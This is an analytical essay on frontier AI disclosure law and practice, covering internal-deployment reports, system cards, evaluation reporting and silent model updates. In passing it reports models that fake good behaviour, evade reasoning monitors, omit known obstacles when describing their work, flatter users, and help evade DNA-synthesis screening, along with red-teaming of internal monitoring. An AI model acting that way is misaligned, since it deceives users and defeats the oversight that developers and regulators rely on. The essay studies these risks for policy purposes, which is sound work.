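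For each danger, the company discusses means, motive and opportunity. Suppose a model writes code for the company's training system. Coding and hacking tests help show whether it has the means to plant a flaw that reviewers would miss. To assess motive, the company can stage situations in which the model seems to be unwatched and see whether it misbehaves. Opportunity depends on whether people check the code before it runs and on how many known bad actions the monitoring software catches. If the danger is that employees will misuse the model, the evidence would include how much more the model helps with dangerous tasks than public models do, how the company vets staff, and how many people can use versions without safety filters.

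Arguments about means will stop holding first, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity depend on how well the controls withstood the latest attempt to break them. Motive is expected to matter most in the long run, but it is also the hardest to measure, since models sometimes fake good behavior.

A decision tree determines when to report:

- A model is in scope if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad motives harder to rule out.
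- If there is no safety case for it yet, or a change has undermined the old one, the developer reports within 14 days.
- Otherwise it reports every three months, mainly to catch small changes that add up.

The reports would include the strongest arguments against their conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Details about insider threats would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because a description of access rules and monitoring would help a malicious employee.

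To meet the "acceptably safe" standard, the developer need only argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI already poses. This sensibly directs attention to what is new about the model, but it also means the standard allows more risk as public models become more dangerous. A company that had released a risky model could then cite it to defend the next one.

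### Four kinds of information

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, start from a different definition. They would cover every model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the same model is already on sale. This seems the better scope for usage, because a flaw in the code that trains the next model does equal damage whether or not customers can also use the model that wrote it. They sort the information into four categories and weigh each one:

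| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk of disclosure | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on coding and AI research tests; share of internal computing | Outsiders can spot jumps in ability and see how fast AI is automating research | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up; testing is a burden | Tell regulators first and the public later; give normalized figures; test at major updates or every 90 days |
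| Usage | Tasks; how long models run without human steering; share of training changes that experts review | Outsiders can see where a failure would do most damage | Reveals private workflows; light oversight invites criticism | Publish general descriptions; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; tests for misalignment | Gives assurance, and experts can find weaknesses | Attackers could exploit the details; poor results embarrass the company | Publish redacted accounts; send sensitive documents through secure channels |
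| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; responses to bad behavior; policy reviews | Shows whether the company has prepared for insider abuse and whether staff can raise concerns | May discourage self-scrutiny; companies can excuse themselves by pointing to weaker competitors | Publish summaries; let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Companies already disclose some of this. Anthropic reported that staff using Mythos Preview estimated a fourfold average gain in productivity, and that it ran a 24-hour alignment test before opening the model to wide internal use. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Sharing details of safeguards also appears to help. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

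Secure channels protect a company's secrets, but its report can still embarrass it. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may find a company's practices inadequate, and argue that the company is better off learning this early. That is true of an honest company with a fixable problem, but a company that expects to be found inadequate has a reason to keep its report vague.

For developers unwilling to disclose everything, the paper recommends four priorities: which bad behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards exist, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The share of changes reviewed is probably the most useful. If it fell from 90% to 40% over two quarters, a regulator would know that something important had changed, even without understanding the model.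 The company would have to say what counts as a review, because an engineer who approves a hundred changes an hour can't examine them properly.

### Weaknesses of the state rules

If a developer sent California a summary on 20 February and started using a model like Mythos Preview four days later, the next quarterly summary would be due on 20 May, 85 days into the model's use. Under the 14-day rule that Delaney and colleagues propose, the state would have a report by 10 March. California also lets the developer choose a longer interval. If it chose a year, the state would have to argue that a year was not "reasonable", because the office has no power to approve the schedule in advance. New York's power to approve schedules will help in practice from 2027, because a company that must write a quarterly summary for New York loses little by sending it to California too. But even a strict quarterly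 schedule is slow for models that change weekly. Charnock and colleagues would combine the two approaches by requiring a report at least every 90 days and after any change in use that the developer judges significant.

A summary can also be accurate but omit the most important information. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before about Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability, according to Axios. A one-page summary could include the rating without mentioning this lower confidence. California's act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter the worst omissions, but it does not expressly let the office demand the full assessment. The office must review incident reports, but it does not have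 to review the summaries. New York is better placed to fix this, because its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and could perhaps specify what a summary must contain.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that others can cite against them. This is less reassuring for internal use, because the framework describes the company's general approach, while claims about a particular model go into a confidential file that outside researchers cannot check. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders need access to verify such claims, and point to a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models.

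The revenue threshold creates another gap. Only large developers owe these summaries, and the states measure size by revenue. A laboratory that never released its models could have a very capable one and almost no revenue. Unless it had a high-revenue affiliate, it would have to tell the states about critical safety incidents but not about its risk assessments. The threshold makes some sense for developers that sell products, since a company with many customers usually has a large income.

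The public sees only the general framework unless a company volunteers more. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so a company can evidently publish a good deal about an unreleased model. Disclosure may lead competitors to race to catch up, and details of monitoring could help a thief. But neither risk is a strong reason to hide that a company is using a model much more capable than its public ones, or to withhold a general account of what the model does inside the company. New York could publish some of this itself. From 2028 its AI office must produce an annual report that can include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, whereas the report California requires from its emergency office covers only incidents.

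## The public report at general release

Officials keep the summaries on internal use confidential, so everyone else has to rely on the transparency report that a frontier developer publishes when it deploys a new model. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and the act's list of what the report must contain is short.

### California's eleven items

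Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven facts:

1. the address of its website
2. a way for a person to contact it
3. the model's release date
4. the languages the model supports
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text, images or sound
6. its intended uses
7. any restrictions or conditions that apply to its use generally

None of these seven facts describes the model's dangers. A developer with $200 million in revenue could report them all in half a page and would not have to publish anything more. The intended uses and restrictions are probably the most valuable, because customers can hold the company to them.

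In the running example, the preview opens on 1 March and the public gets the model on 1 April. The act does not define which of these is the release date, so a careful developer would give both.

Large developers must add four summaries. These cover the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their safety framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took for this model under the framework, such as adding safeguards or restricting who can use it. Developers may lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved.

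The act sets no minimum length for these summaries and does not require test scores, methods or margins of error. If a company commits in its framework to a detailed study of cyberattacks, the public will get a summary of that study, but a vague framework can leave the public with little detail. The California Legislature encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

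The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to the report, but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer therefore doesn't violate the ban by making an honest and reasonable mistake about its model.

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Because a developer can publish it at the moment of launch, outsiders may have no time to read it beforehand, so it is a poor warning. It is mainly useful later, to customers deciding whether to buy and to investigators who want to know what the company believed at launch.

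A developer complies if it publishes the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card". This saves companies from writing it twice. But the act doesn't require them to label the eleven items or keep them together, so readers may have to search for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, is published as a website with dozens of separate pages and as a PDF.

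New York and Illinois follow California's list closely, so one document should normally serve for all three states. They differ from California mainly in the conditions around the report. Both also require a disclosure statement before a large developer may deploy, and Illinois has an exception for research access that can make the report due later there.

### What the EU and the training-data laws add

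California's list omits an account of the training data and technical help for companies that build on the model, though many readers want them.

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. A bank building a customer-service tool, for example, needs to know where the model fails and what it can connect to. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its license, how it interacts with other software, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer can share the documentation only with its customers, although the Code of Practice encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of it.

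The second document is a public summary of the training content, following a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The developer describes how much data of each kind it used and where the data came from: public data sets, licensed material, websites, users, or other AI models. For material collected from the web, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. It also explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. Even developers of free and open-source models must publish this summary.

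The template is more informative about sources than about quantities. It offers three bands for the amount of text, and the highest begins at 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Most frontier models probably fall in that band, so it does little to distinguish them. A newspaper can check whether its site is on the list of domains, but if the site is missing, the newspaper can't tell whether the developer collected nothing from it or too little for it to reach the top 10%.

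Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to publishing a third document, a shortened version of their Model Report, only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information.

California has a separate law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013, which has applied since January 2026. It covers generative AI systems of any size released since the start of 2022. Developers must post documentation on their training data before making a system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. The documentation includes the sources or owners of the data sets and whether the data sets contain copyrighted or personal material.

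The phrase "publicly available" sets a different deadline from "deploy". In the running example, the transparency report is due with the preview on 1 March, the training-data documentation probably on 1 April, and the EU's two compulsory documents on 1 May. To avoid mistakes, a developer could have everything ready by 1 March.

The proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, first introduced in Congress in December 2023, would have the Federal Trade Commission set national standards for what developers disclose about their training data and how they train their models.

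System cards are a poor substitute for these documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Copyright holders cannot learn from this whether their work was used.

### One system card compared with the legal list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. The two products have the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy rules including California's act and the EU Code.

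| Item in California's list | What Anthropic provides | How well it covers the item |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Address on the cover | Fully |
| Contact | Link to the general support page | Fully |
| Release date | Date of the card, on the cover | By implication; the introduction gives no separate date |
| Languages | The model is "multilingual", with quality that varies by language | Thinly; the introduction has no list, though a later chapter reports two multilingual tests |
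| Kinds of output | Text only | Fully |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable; vetted people and organizations for Mythos | Thinly; readers must work out suitable tasks from the test results |
| Restrictions | Link to the Usage Policy; description of the extra safeguards | Well, but the rules are in another document |
| Risk assessments | Chapters on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, misalignment and cyberattacks | Far beyond a summary |
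| Results | A conclusion for each area, often with its uncertainty | Far beyond a summary |
| Outside evaluators | A statement that most tests were in-house; details in later chapters | Well, but scattered |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, monitoring and access programs; link to the framework | Well, but hard to match to particular promises |

The simplest items in the public report are the weakest. Anthropic's system card has 45 pages on its main risk assessments and cyber tests, but a Portuguese-speaking customer can't learn from the introduction whether the model supports Portuguese. The omission would take ten minutes to fix and probably reflects what the staff who write system cards care about.

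Anthropic reports its risk results much more candidly than the law requires. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On manipulation, it reports that a version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of risk. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the test was too easy and used simulated people. A company could legally have left the result out, at least if its framework didn't treat manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

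About 98 pages cover subjects that no item on California's list clearly requires. These are child safety, mental health, political bias, attacks that hide instructions in web pages, the model's general abilities, and its welfare, meaning whether it may have interests of its own that deserve care. Another 49 pages report on whether the model deceives people or evades oversight. That chapter is less clearly optional, because much of it concerns loss of control, which California counts as a catastrophic risk.

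Anthropic organizes the card's main risk chapter around its Responsible Scaling Policy, an older voluntary document, but names a separate framework for legal compliance. A reader who wants to know whether the company did what that framework promises must compare the card, the policy and the framework. The card is also unclear about Mythos's safeguards. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", but in the introduction it writes that Mythos "has no safeguards". If some safeguards were active during a test, the score may understate what the model can do.

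System cards also contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and posted a list of corrections two days later. Several figures had been labelled with the wrong model's name, and the text had given the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one test. OpenAI replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on a medical test nineteen days after launch because it had run the test with the wrong settings. Both companies deserve credit for publishing change logs, which let readers see what the original contained.

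### What makes a test result checkable

If a company reports only that its model scored 59% on a virology test, readers cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) sets out what else they need in a checklist of 28 questions for reports on chemical and biological tests. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. At most 23 of the questions apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a test marked by people needs different details from one marked by software.

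Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

| Part of the checklist | What the developer should report | What the three cards contained |
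|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The danger the test relates to; which scores would raise or settle concern; a sample question | No sample question in any card |
| Construction | Number and type of questions; how the developer marked the answers | o3's card named the question format used in a virology test, but did not explain how it affected the score |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; active safeguards; how hard testers tried to get the best performance | No full description of the testers' efforts |
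| Performance | Average score; uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions | Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Baseline | Scores of human experts, or another suitable comparison | Google omitted the human scores for that test; the other two included them |
| Interpretation | The conclusion; what would have disproved it; time allowed for analysis; disagreements | No concrete statement of what would have disproved a conclusion |

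The best-documented test in o3's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The best-documented test in Opus 4's card met 11 of 23, and the one in Gemini's met 5 of 19. At least one card fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven, so companies could close most of the gaps by copying one another.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model finds faults in laboratory procedures by picking the one correct answer to each question. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format was probably no longer able to distinguish the two models, so a reader of the card would have missed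 a real improvement. OpenAI could have warned readers about the easier format, although it could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the card.

In the Gemini card, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Even so, a model that is about as good as an expert calls for very different safeguards from one that is only somewhat better than its predecessor.

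This evidence is limited because the three cards predate the checklist and the researchers chose them for their unusual detail. Practice has also changed since. For example, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some of the tests in its GPT-6 Astra card. But it also warns that the scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so readers can't assume that the difference between two models' scores is the improvement since the older model's launch.

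STREAM assesses how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could answer every question on the checklist about a badly designed test, but readers could at least see that the design was bad. If a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the card.

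Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, record who carried out an evaluation, what they were asked to examine, what access and computing resources they had, and who reviewed their work. These details matter because a technically sound test can still mean little if the evaluators had two days and could use only the public product.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) supplies much of this information for one model. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tested several configurations, including one with no biological safeguards. With the external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous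 genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request.

The dates matter as much as the finding. SecureBio had about 16 working days between first access and release, fewer than the 20 that the EU Code recommends for most evaluations. It had only a week with the updated versions before its final report. A summary stating that "an outside evaluator tested the model's biological safeguards" would satisfy California's third item but leave out both the short schedule and the repair that resulted from the testing.

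### A bare score, rewritten

Imagine that a developer prints this sentence in a system card:

> The model scored 41% on our internal virology test, below our 50% threshold of concern.

It sounds reassuring. Now suppose the company had written this instead:

> Before testing, we decided that at a score of 50% we could no longer rule out that the model gives a novice the help of a trained virologist. The release snapshot, 0812, answered 33 of 80 short-answer questions correctly (41%; 95% interval 30% to 52%). It refused 15 questions, which we marked wrong. We then tested a version trained from the same base without refusals, with web search and a prompt we had spent two weeks improving on separate questions. It answered 44 correctly (55%; interval 44% to 66%). Ten virologists with doctorates, who had web access and 30 minutes per question, averaged 38%. We treat the threshold as crossed.

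The first sentence was accurate but misleading. The model version explains much of the difference. The release snapshot refused 15 questions, so its score reflected refusals as well as knowledge. Anyone who got around the refusals would have something closer to the 55% model. The prompting effort also matters, because attackers will look for better prompts too.

The uncertainty comes from the small number of questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% interval is roughly

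*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The 95% confidence interval for the first result is 0.41 ± 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59/80), or 0.41 ± 0.11, so even the reassuring score was compatible with a model above the threshold. To halve the margin, the company would need four times as many questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of all those that could test the skill, which is rarely quite true.

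The human baseline lets readers question the threshold. Experts averaged 38%, so the company had set the threshold well above the level of the people whose help it was worried about. It may have had a good reason, but readers of the short version would not have known to ask for one. The longer passage is about 110 words and discloses no trade secrets or dangerous details.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

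STREAM covers individual tests, while *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores whole companies. Its team began in 2023 by defining 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses information such as the data, labor or computing behind its main model. The researchers collected public information on ten companies, scored it, let the companies contest the scores, and published the results. For the second edition, in May 2024, fourteen companies submitted their own reports, and some disclosed information for the first time.

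The third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and how people used their models after release. IBM came first with 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the large frontier laboratories scored in the middle. The index suggests that these laboratories want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to come first.

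The fall is partly due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It also added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. The fall therefore doesn't show that developers withheld a third more than in 2024, though the low scores on training data are consistent with the single sentence on the subject in OpenAI's card.

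A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its developer's tests are good. The index gives points for disclosure on many subjects, from labor to energy, and a company can get the same point for disclosing a weak safety test as for disclosing a strong one. IBM's models are well behind the frontier, so its score of 95 is little guide to how to report on a model that can find unknown software flaws. The 2025 edition came out before California's act took effect, so it can't be used to judge whether the legal duty has changed anything. The next edition should make that possible if the team keeps the indicators stable.

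### Whether longer reports are more informative

System cards have become so long that even regular readers skip parts. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review of the 319-page card for those models, says it skips "various things" because of the length. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says much of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks just as one would expect.

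The cards also arrive quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI published at least five between June and November 2026. By the time a university group had properly studied the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had replaced the model, as it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A card's length can also protect a company, because few people will notice a bad result on page 131 even though the company has disclosed it.

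But shorter cards would not help much if companies cut the wrong parts. An expert in one field needs only one chapter but wants it to be complete. The omissions Reed and colleagues found were mostly small details, such as the number of questions, a human score or one sample question. Including them for every dangerous-capability test would lengthen a card by a few pages. Removing the routine results on general abilities would save far more pages, though customers probably read those more than any others.

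Public reports work better when they put the most important findings first. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6.2 has seven points, several of them unflattering. The company reports that its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen before it adjusted the models' refusals, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz could respond to each point in a line or two, and praised the company for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly. Most people will read only the overview, so it matters that the company included the bad news there.

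States could make these reports easier to use, with little extra work, by requiring a one-page index. California lets a developer place the eleven required items anywhere in a document of any length. An index would list each item with a one-sentence answer and the page number of the evidence, so a customer could find the supported languages and a specialist could find the virology results. It would also expose gaps, because a company would have to write something for each item or leave the line visibly blank.

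## Reporting changes to a released model

A transparency report describes a model at launch, but the developer can change the model as soon as the next day. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, without changing the model's name, then withdrew the update because it had made the model flatter people. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

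Updates are far more common than launches. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a Future Society study of 143 updates that five developers listed in their changelogs between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The first figure is generous because it counts wider distribution as well as new abilities. But the updates did make launch-day results out of date, as updated models scored on average 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning tests than they had at first release. The study could not include unannounced changes.

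### What can change behind a product name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the developer does not disclose.

Some changes alter the model itself. The developer can train the model further, replace it with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or store its weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at four bits. This reduction saves a lot of money, but rounding the weights can change some of the model's answers.

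A developer can also change a released model without changing its weights. It can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can adjust the safety classifiers, separate programs that block risky requests and answers, or the routing rules that decide which model handles a question. It can also connect the model to new tools or let it use more computing power for each answer. These changes can matter as much as retraining. A model that could only describe a cyberattack might be able to carry one out once it can run commands on a computer.

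The name often stays the same when the model changes because customers' software requests a model by name through an application programming interface (API). Some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refer to a specific snapshot. Others are aliases, which the developer can point to a newer snapshot at any time. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Aliases let customers get improvements without rewriting their software, but a clinic that tested its assistant on an alias in May may be using a different model by July.

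A model offered under one name can also differ between hosts, the companies that run models on their own servers for customers. Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. Together AI runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at four-bit precision, while Groq runs the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

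### When US states require a new report

All three states require another transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. California's act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they have to interpret the phrase themselves.

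Letting developers define which changes require a report allows the definition to keep up with the technology, and Anthropic endorsed the act partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. But two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. A large developer must follow its published definition, but it can loosen the definition later if it publishes the change with reasons. A definition such as "changes that significantly affect the model's risk" would satisfy the act and be very hard to violate.

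It is also unclear whether changes outside the weights count as modifying a model. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a safety classifier is separate software. A developer could therefore argue that switching off the filter for biological weapons does not modify its model, even though this might increase the danger more than months of training would. A well-written framework would count changes to safeguards as modifications.

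Later training counts toward the states' threshold, so a model can also become a frontier model after release. If a company trains a model with 9.5×10^25 operations, releases it, and later adds 0.8×10^25, the updated version needs a transparency report even though the original did not.

### When signatories must update the EU Model Report

The Code of Practice is more specific. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code gives five examples:

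- One of the conditions that the developer had said would undo its case has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing per answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
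- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do both. Each update must include a changelog with a version number, the date and the reasons for the update.

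The AI Office may still receive the update after users receive the change. Suppose the developer in the running example, whose model reached the EU market on 1 May, wants to let the model run commands on users' computers from Monday 10 August. The developer decides that this change undermines its earlier case, finishes the assessment and approves the new report on Friday 7 August. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access, so the report could arrive as late as 14 August. If the developer also qualifies for the extension the Code allows for a first report, the full update could arrive as late as 4 September.

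A signatory must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed", if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as one already assessed. Propensities are the model's tendencies, such as flattery, and affordances are what it has access to.

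OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a looser version of this rule. Every six months, the company will consider whether the report needs updating, and it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". This exemption doesn't mention changes to the model's tendencies or access. A model update like the one to GPT-4o, which affected the model's manner more than its abilities, could therefore fall within OpenAI's exemption but not the Code's. OpenAI might still have to update the report under its general rule, which covers anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. It also plans occasional "lighter-touch" evaluations to decide whether a report needs updating, and the release of an updated model may prompt one.

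### When someone else modifies the model

EU law treats a developer's own changes to a model differently from changes made by another company. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) counts everything the developer does after starting the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could sell five versions under five names and they would still count as one model, whose documentation the developer must keep up to date.

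A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. In the earlier example, a second company took a model pretrained with 8×10^25 operations and added 3×10^25. That is 37.5% of the original, so the company would become a provider in the EU, although it is probably not a frontier developer in California. It would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. Its technical documentation could be limited to its changes and the data used for them.

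This threshold can be lower if the original developer does not disclose how much computing it used for training. If the second company did not know that figure and could not estimate it, its threshold would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. This is an eighth of the 2.7×10^25 that would otherwise apply. Companies that build on a model may therefore take on legal duties because its developer withheld its training figures.

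The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold for now. The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of a modification's effect, since a company can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. Under the guidelines, such a company could still count as a provider, because the threshold is only an indicator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold more like a fixed rule, but also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

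### What developers disclose in practice

To find out how well outsiders can follow such changes, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that offer their own APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions covered version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They also scored seven hosts on four separate questions.

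One author scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where current pages were not enough, the scorer used archived copies from up to a year earlier. The other author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar cases had been treated alike, but did not independently rescore the companies.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI came first with 23 and Meta last with 8, though Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

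| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| A version or date in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation on how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
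| The exact snapshot that the developer tested | 1 of 9, partially |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety results, but readers cannot tell which product the results apply to. The failure to link usage policies to model versions matters least, since customers can follow a single policy for all models more easily. The missing information about chatbots is more serious, because most members of the public use models through them. A regulator who sees a chatbot misbehave cannot tell whether a bank's software runs the same model.

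Only Anthropic partly succeeded. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is sensible for judging the worst case, but customers cannot learn from it how the released model behaves.

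The study measures disclosure, so it cannot show how often developers make silent updates or whether any of those updates caused harm. A company could score badly without ever changing a model. The most reliable findings are those that no developer met a particular criterion, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The total scores depend more on one person's judgment and on how many points each question carries.

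### Checking GPT-5 against its system card

A developer can publish detailed safety results without identifying which version of the model it tested. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for each category of risky request, but it lists them under "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not specify in the card which snapshot it tested.

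Suppose an auditor checks a published safety score of 99% for one category by sending similar requests to the August snapshot, and finds that 95% of the answers are safe. OpenAI may have tested a different snapshot, or tested this one and changed a filter since. Her requests may have been harder than OpenAI's, or the published score may have been wrong. She cannot tell which of these explains the difference, so she cannot fairly accuse the company of anything or reassure its customers.

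If OpenAI named the snapshot in the card and she trusted the API, she could rule out the first explanation. The API's reply includes the name of the model that produced it, but the company supplies that name, and outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones that were tested. Contract terms that limit outside testing make checking harder still.

### What a content hash can establish

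A content hash, a short string calculated from a file, would provide a more reliable link than a name. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a different one. With a sound method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies every model version by its hash and keeps old versions available. Someone who tests a model there can note the hash and request the same version a year later.

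Abraham and Bucknall treat this as evidence that fixed snapshots are technically feasible, which seems right. They also write that a tester can use the hash to verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. That is true only if the host is honest, because the tester sees the hash the host sends back but never the file. A dishonest host could load a cheaper model and keep sending the old hash. If the weights are public, the tester can download them and calculate the hash herself, but this still does not prove that the host used those weights to answer her.

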